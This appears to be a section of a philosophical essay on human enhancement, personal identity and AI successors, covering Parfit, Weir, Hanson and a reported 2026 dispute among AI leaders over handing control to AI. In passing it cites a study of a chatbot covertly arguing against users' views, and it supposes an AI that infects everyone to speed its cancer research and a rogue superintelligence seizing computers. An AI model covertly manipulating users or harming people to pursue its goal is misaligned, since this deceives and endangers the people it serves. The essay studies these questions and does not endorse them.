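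Someone who changes their mind because of good evidence has made that change themselves, so persuasion doesn't necessarily overwrite an agent. It is more worrying when people don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

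This is reassuring about slow, hidden changes in political views. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds strong effects in experiments but no evidence of them in real politics. The result may not extend to an assistant like Nadia's. An economic policy comes up only occasionally, but she asks her assistant every day how to handle colleagues and what to do next. The participants also started with a view for the chatbot to argue against, and people may be easier to lead on questions they have never considered.

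### Which effects last

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so their results could reflect a temporary reluctance to work hard after getting easy answers. The Polish study covered three months in which the doctors were still using the software for other patients. Neither study shows whether people would recover after they stopped using AI. People can often regain a skill they have stopped practicing, as they do when they return to a language they once spoke, but nobody has measured how long that takes after years of relying on AI.

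Opinion studies have followed people for somewhat longer. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in experiments, about half of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but didn't make anyone more confident, even when the AI argued for what they already thought.

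An effect that fades can still become permanent if its cause keeps recurring. Suppose one conversation with a chatbot moves someone's opinion by 4 points, and half of any shift fades each month. Three months after a single conversation, only half a point remains. With a new conversation every month, the shift just after each one grows from 4 points to 6, then 7, and levels off at 8. This assumes that every conversation has the same effect, which probably overstates the chatbot's influence. But for someone with a permanent implant, it may never matter whether an effect would fade once the implant was removed.

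### Reading and schooling changed minds too

People have been altering their minds with inventions for thousands of years, and few describe this as being replaced. Brennan counts education as an enhancement that society already accepts, and education deeply affects how people reason. In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain island is in the far north, then asked what colour its bears were. Many of those without schooling declined to guess about a place they hadn't visited, while people with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white.

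Learning to read also seems to take over some of the brain's existing structure. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that the brain region that responds to written words responded somewhat less to faces in readers than in people who couldn't read. Readers don't regret this change, and we still consider a child who has learned to read the same person.

That may be partly because people approve of reading. Kevin Tobia found that people are more inclined to say someone is no longer the same person after a change for the worse than after a change for the better (discussed in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*). If approval helps explain our relaxed attitude to schooling, that attitude is weak evidence that schooling preserves the agent, since we might feel the same about any change we had come to like.

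A better reason to treat schooling differently from the most radical enhancements is that pupils learn to read with the learning machinery, drives and bodies they already have, from teachers who have the same. They can be bored by a lesson or disagree with it. School adds a lot of content and takes over some brain tissue, but it leaves a child's capacity for shame, hunger and affection roughly unchanged. The comparison therefore supports enhancements that add layers, and perhaps some devices that take over a function. It gives much less support to retuning drives or replacing the brain, which have no precedent in writing or schooling.

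### What to check before each step

A person considering an enhancement could first record what they can do and how they judge things. Suppose Nadia writes down her answers to 100 questions about what she would do in various situations, including a few strange ones, and answers them again some weeks after the operation. She shouldn't expect a perfect match, since people in the study by Park and colleagues gave the same answers as two weeks earlier only about 81 percent of the time. If 78 of her answers match, the implant may have changed nothing. If only 55 match, it has probably changed a great deal, and she can look at which answers are different. She should keep the first list for comparison after every later step, because comparing herself only with last month would hide a slow drift.

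Other checks depend on the kind of enhancement:

- **For a layer,** she can find out who is able to update it, and whether she will be told.
- **For a device that takes over a function,** she can practise without it regularly and compare her results with her earlier ones, as the Polish study did for its doctors.
- **For retuned drives,** she can change one at a time, start with something that wears off, and decide in advance what would make her stop. Brennan suggests relying on friends and family too, since they may notice a change that feels natural from the inside.
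- **For new concepts,** she can ask what her most important commitments would mean if the categories behind them disappeared, and settle the unclear cases while she still sees them in the old way.

Replacement needs the most care because the old part won't be available for comparison later. Like Moravec's patient with the button, Nadia could insist on keeping both the old and new parts for a trial of perhaps a year and comparing them on everything the tissue used to do. If by the end she no longer cares about the differences, she should ask someone who knew her before the trial to look at the results.

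## Does it matter whether the successors are the same agents?

Nadia's year of comparing old and new parts is worthwhile only if it matters that the person who exists afterward is Nadia. Perhaps it would be just as good if someone else remembered her life, loved her friends and finished her projects. Parfit thought something similar was true of everyone.

### What matters in survival

Parfit's argument starts from the operation that puts each half of a brain into a new body. Weir (2024) retells it with computers in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. Suppose technicians transfer your mind to Computer 1, and you survive because the upload is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. If they also transferred your mind to Computer 2, you would be neither upload, just as the original person is neither Lefty nor Righty after the brain operation.

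Yet your relation to the upload on Computer 1 is the same in both cases. It has your memories and aims, and it got them from you in the same way. The only difference is that the double transfer creates a second upload, perhaps in another building. If identity were what mattered, you should welcome the single transfer and fear the double one as much as death. Parfit found this absurd and asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that each upload would give you what matters in survival, although neither would be you.

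The argument assumes that another person's existence can't take away what makes survival worth having. A second upload would cause trouble, since both would want the same job and marriage. But people lose jobs and marriages without dying, so the trouble doesn't make the double transfer as bad as death. The argument also depends on a theory on which you survive the single transfer, and Olson would deny that you do.

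Parfit also argued from borderline cases. In Weir's example, a surgeon replaces half your brain with powerful silicon circuits. If identity consists in degrees of continuity, people have to decide how much continuity counts as survival, and their decision will be partly arbitrary. It would be strange if anything as important as your life depended on such a decision.

According to Parfit, psychological connectedness and continuity matter instead. *Never forget where you came from*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, calls the combination Relation R and distinguishes the Moderate View, that Relation R justifies people's special concern for their own future, from the Extreme View, that nothing justifies it. People also have something like Relation R with others, for instance through shared memories.

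If Parfit is right, copying is a less serious problem for people who hope to become AI systems. A thousand equal copies could each have what matters, even if none of them was the original. But his view also makes the continuity argument's conclusion, that the AI systems will be us, much less valuable than it sounds.

### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists want people to use technology to escape ageing, death and other human limits. They usually promise survival. Bostrom has called for speed because 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman, meaning so enhanced that they are no longer clearly human. His fictional "Letter from Utopia" is signed "Your Possible Future Self".

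Weir argues that transhumanists can't consistently combine this promise with their usual account of how technology would keep it:

1. The usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is that you will escape death and enjoy a much better life.
2. This is a good reason only if your own future existence matters a great deal.
3. Your own future existence matters a great deal only if identity is a deep further fact, such as the presence of an indivisible soul.
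4. The usual reason for thinking that you could become posthuman is that a person is just a pattern of psychological or physical continuity.
5. Identity can't be both a deep further fact and just a pattern.

Weir calls the result a "philosophical bait-and-switch". Transhumanists have most reason to attack the claim, taken from Parfit, that survival matters greatly only if identity is a deep fact.

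The philosopher Ernest Sosa attacks it by imagining someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for six-sided solids with square faces. When they learn that cubes are such solids, they should start valuing the solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Similarly, people who learn that survival is only a kind of continuity should start valuing that continuity. Weir replies with the example of someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness. When they learn that amethyst is ordinary violet quartz, they can reasonably lose interest in it.

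Which comparison is better depends on why people want to survive. A man who wants to live because he believes in his immortal soul is like the amethyst lover. But a woman who wants to live to see her daughter grow up never relied on a theory of identity, so discovering that she has no soul gives her little reason to stop wanting to live. Sosa's analogy seems right for her, though he still has to defend the view that a double transfer is a disaster.

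Mark Johnston avoids that result by holding that identity matters in ordinary life, but that in bizarre cases such as division people can reasonably extend their self-concern to whoever continues them. Weir answers that transhumanists propose to make the bizarre cases common. David Lewis's theory, on which two people were there all along, has a different problem. If someone destroys Computer 2 after the double transfer, one of those two people dies, although an upload psychologically continuous with that person is still running. Lewis conceded that in such a case a person can rationally want only that someone continuous with them exists.

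A transhumanist could instead accept that identity is a deep fact and argue that people would still survive uploading. Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement doesn't assume any particular theory of identity. Weir objects that a person could probably survive having 1 percent of their brain replaced with a Lego brick, since some head injuries do similar damage, but nobody could survive having their whole brain replaced with Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon duplicates would keep the brain working, but this answers Weir only if preserving function preserves the person, which is what Chalmers needed to show. Bostrom and others hope that a superintelligent AI could tell us which procedures people survive. Weir doubts that more computing power would help, because physical and psychological facts alone wouldn't reveal where a soul had gone, a problem that religious believers can leave to God.

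Transhumanists have a stronger argument if they accept the reductive view and compare uploading with ordinary life. If the view is true, nothing deeper than memories, aims and a continuing brain connects Nadia tonight to Nadia tomorrow, yet she still has reason to take medicine that will keep her alive next year. If an upload would have the same psychological links to her, and those links are what matter, she has just as much reason to want the upload to exist. Weir thinks the links deserve only modest concern, but then Nadia would also have less reason to take the medicine.

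This reply works for a faithful upload but helps much less with radical enhancement because, as Weir points out, people who value the links have reason to prefer enhancements that preserve as many as possible. Suppose Nadia cares about each future month in proportion to the share of her present links that remains, and she loses 1 percent of the remaining links each month. An endless life would then be worth only as much to her now as 100 months with every link intact (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100). An enhancement that made every month twice as good but tripled the monthly loss to 3 percent would reduce the total to about 67. If some links were permanent, an endless life could be worth far more, so she would have reason to ask which links an enhancement preserves.

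### Is descent enough?

Weir would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than through digital replicas. Hanson thinks AI systems can continue humanity in much the same way, without anyone having to be identical to them. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says he means "descendants" literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to produce more of the same. Both genes and culture can pass on features.

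AI systems learn from human culture, so they count as descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson lists laughter, love, law and liberty among the things people are passing on to them. He compares fear of AI with a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people living in space one day become dominant. He argues that before anyone lives in space, the future space people are descendants rather than rivals, and that evolution favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

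Hanson also appeals to history in *AI is Acceleration*. He observes that descendants have repeatedly become more capable than their living ancestors, won most conflicts with them and changed values without their permission, yet ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. He expects AI to continue this pattern faster, and warns that ancestors could prevent it only by gaining unprecedented powers over their descendants.

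This argument avoids every problem about personal identity, but it depends heavily on what counts as a "descendant". A daughter inherits her parents' genes and usually receives their care, while a student may inherit only a teacher's ideas. Hanson accepts that a novel can be its author's descendant, and even that a kicked pebble has descendants among the pebbles it knocks forward. He adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of one's features, need one's support and are likely to last. But then descent itself contributes little to the argument, because people still have to decide which features they want to pass on. A reader of the essay complained that Hanson had not explained why anyone should care about descendants of this kind. Evolution favors leaving descendants, but that doesn't give people a reason to care about these ones, just as it doesn't give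 them a reason to avoid contraceptives.

The historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because past changes in values took place within one species with shared evolved drives. An ancient Athenian and a person today disagree about slavery, but both know hunger, shame and affection for their children, and both learned their values with human brains. If those shared drives limited how far human values could move, we can infer little from past changes about how far values could move in minds that lack them.

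A philosopher who examined Hanson's view in an online essay doubts that AI systems will have human-like values just because companies train them to fit into a human economy. Law and social pressure might also stop protecting people once AI systems held most of the power. He then considers what the ancient Greeks would think of us. If Aristotle would agree that slavery is wrong after hearing the arguments, modern values are partly an improvement by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning drove most of the change in values. If Hanson is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected. We should then expect to be horrified by our own successors, and it is hard to see why we should welcome that.

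Almost any successor would be glad to exist with its own values, even one that wanted to cause as much suffering as possible, so pointing out that people today are glad the Greeks didn't fix the values of the future doesn't answer the question. The critic still shares some of Hanson's unease about one generation controlling the values of the next. He distinguishes influencing who comes to exist from forcibly changing someone who already does, but admits that this doesn't fully excuse AI developers, since they repeatedly reshape a system during training instead of creating a finished mind from nothing.

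### Choosing successors on purpose

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça regard human extinction as a tragedy, but they propose preparing AI successors to carry on what is valuable about human life if climate change or a pandemic made extinction unavoidable. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, agrees that planning for the worst can be responsible, although the same effort might do more good by preventing the catastrophe. The plan would also be unreliable against a rogue superintelligent AI, which might take the successors' computers for itself. A friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors could probably protect people too.

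Lavazza and Vilaça allow that the successors might not be conscious. Erler argues that if a system can have beliefs, desires and memories without any experience, it could be psychologically continuous with a person, who might then survive as an unconscious machine. He doubts that many people would want this, and asks how many would choose extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote great books that nobody would ever consciously read. If such a life isn't worth much to the person living it, being the same person isn't enough to make a successor valuable. Erler concludes that the proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious.

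He also distinguishes "benign" extinction, in which the species ends but its members live on in another form, from the usual kind. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* shows that this distinction depends on what "we" are. Some AI systems could perhaps be among us if we are minds, but none could if we are animals. A definition of humanity has to be broad enough to include distant descendants who have evolved into a new species, but not so broad that it counts a dangerous AI as one of us and its victory as our survival.

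Other supporters of succession favor it even without a catastrophe. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who compares AI systems to children who "grow into their own beings", and the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagines minds as far above people as people are above rodents. Kulveit suggests that such ideas spread because they relieve a painful conflict for people who build AI and also believe it could end humanity. A reader objected that Kulveit was explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that belief in AI danger could be explained in a similar way.

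Kulveit argues in his appendix that individual people, and humanity as a whole, could still become much wiser, and should do so before making an irreversible choice about replacement. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a small group could bring about succession only by force or trickery. He also accuses supporters of succession of defending the modest claim that some form of it might one day be good, then treating the forms likely to happen by default as good. These arguments are strong against anyone who wants to hurry, but weaker against someone who thinks a later, wiser humanity might choose AI successors, because Kulveit allows for that himself.

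### Identity and values come apart

Whether successors are the same agents and whether they have good values are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Good values | Bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Same agents | A kind doctor gains better judgement through enhancement and stays kind | Someone takes the vampire pill, or a tyrant gains new powers and keeps the same aims |
| Different agents | Parents raise a child who becomes a good adult | An AI system trained to cure cancer infects everyone to speed up its research |

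In an online parable, the vampire pill makes you young, strong and brilliant, but it also inverts your values, so that you want to torture people, starting with those you love most. You would keep your memories and feel wonderful about the change. You could refuse the pill without a theory of ethics, because it turns you against everything you now care about.

The parable treats the vampire as someone else, but several accounts of identity imply that it would be you. On biological accounts, you would survive because the same organism is still alive. If 900 of your 1,000 direct psychological connections are memories, skills and factual beliefs, the pill could leave 90 percent of your connections intact, far above Parfit's threshold. If you understood the pill's effects and chose to take it, you might also count as the author of the change, and so as the same agent on Korsgaard's view.

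Someone who thinks that an agent's goals determine its identity can say that the pill replaces you. On the same view, a tyrant who gains superhuman abilities and keeps every aim is still the same agent. Continuity of this kind protects other people only if the agent's values were good to begin with.

Asking people who have already changed won't settle whether a change is good. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul describes vampires who drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have become vampires and say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. Their advice is good evidence that people like being vampires once they have changed, but people who had taken the cruel pill might recommend it just as warmly.

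A well-raised child shows that good successors don't have to be continuous with their predecessors. The child is a different person who makes different decisions, but the parents may still be happy to leave them the family home, the business and the care of younger relatives. The parents might trust the child more than they would trust themselves after a drastic operation. This example shows that good values can pass to someone new, but it doesn't prove that engineers can give good values to a machine, because children start with human drives and a human body.

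### What continuity could do for AI safety

If the continuity argument were sound, it would remove one objection to a future without biological humans, because some of the people who began the process would still be alive. Enhancement could also help with alignment if it preserved people's aims and ways of judging as well as their identity. Engineers wouldn't have to describe compassion or fairness to a machine from scratch, because an enhanced person would already understand them. This would be an advantage, since existing methods for giving AI systems good values are unreliable.

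But a person's existing values may not be good enough. Suppose one person in 100 would badly misuse superhuman abilities, and nobody can identify these people in advance. If 100 randomly chosen people received those abilities, the chance that none of them was dangerous would be about 37 percent. With 1,000 people, it would be about 1 in 23,000. Even if everyone remained exactly the same agent, the dangerous people would still be dangerous. Careful selection could improve the odds, but then much of the safety would come from the selection rather than from continuity.

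Even decent people have never held such power, so their past behaviour may not predict how they would use it. If enhancement preserved the person but value drift or new concepts changed what they wanted, the continuity argument would give almost no assurance about how they would act. Enhancing humans would also do nothing to control AI systems that had never been people.

### The dispute of November 2026

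Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to give AI control where lives or safety were at stake, and that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made those decisions less well.

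Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post. He argued that defenders of autocracy have always promised better decisions, and that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if the promise is true. The same argument, he wrote, "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing a society from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He said automating tasks could save lives, but could also destroy jobs or let AI systems improve faster than people could control. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling similar products. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

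The rivals had stated their position before the report appeared. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and called for technology that gives all humans more agency, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

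In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the idea of a handover the "silent consensus." OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he based on his lecture and wrote in a personal capacity, describes a company whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people. If human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to give up control, and the same could happen across the economy. Ball said in the lecture that the consensus exists because people think this outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an AI lab employee who fits that description. He expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently, and said this wasn't the outcome he preferred but was better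 than everyone dying.

Outside critics found the companies' answers incomplete. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the related complaint that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build the technology at all.

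None of the positions reported here relies on the continuity argument. The dispute is about systems that companies train and own, and all sides treat these systems as separate from the people who might hand them power. Musk comes closest to the argument. He expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", and supports adding machine computation to the brain so that people can keep an advantage.

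Some of the positions would change if the AI systems were enhanced people. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball defends what he calls "human chauvinism" because people built civilisation and their history entitles them to keep directing it. An AI system that was still one of those people could claim the same history. On Hanson's view, even a system that had never been a person could claim to inherit it. Amodei's case against rule by AI would apply either way, because an uploaded person who governed everyone else without their consent would also be an autocrat.

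The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would depend on who counts as a person. If heavily enhanced people count, each improvement to them could justify a more powerful AI system, and people who had refused enhancement would fall further behind both the enhanced people and the AI. If regulators compared AI only with unenhanced people, these limits would stay the same, but regulators would have to decide whether the limits also applied to someone like Ngo's hero, who began as a man and now runs on hundreds of processors.
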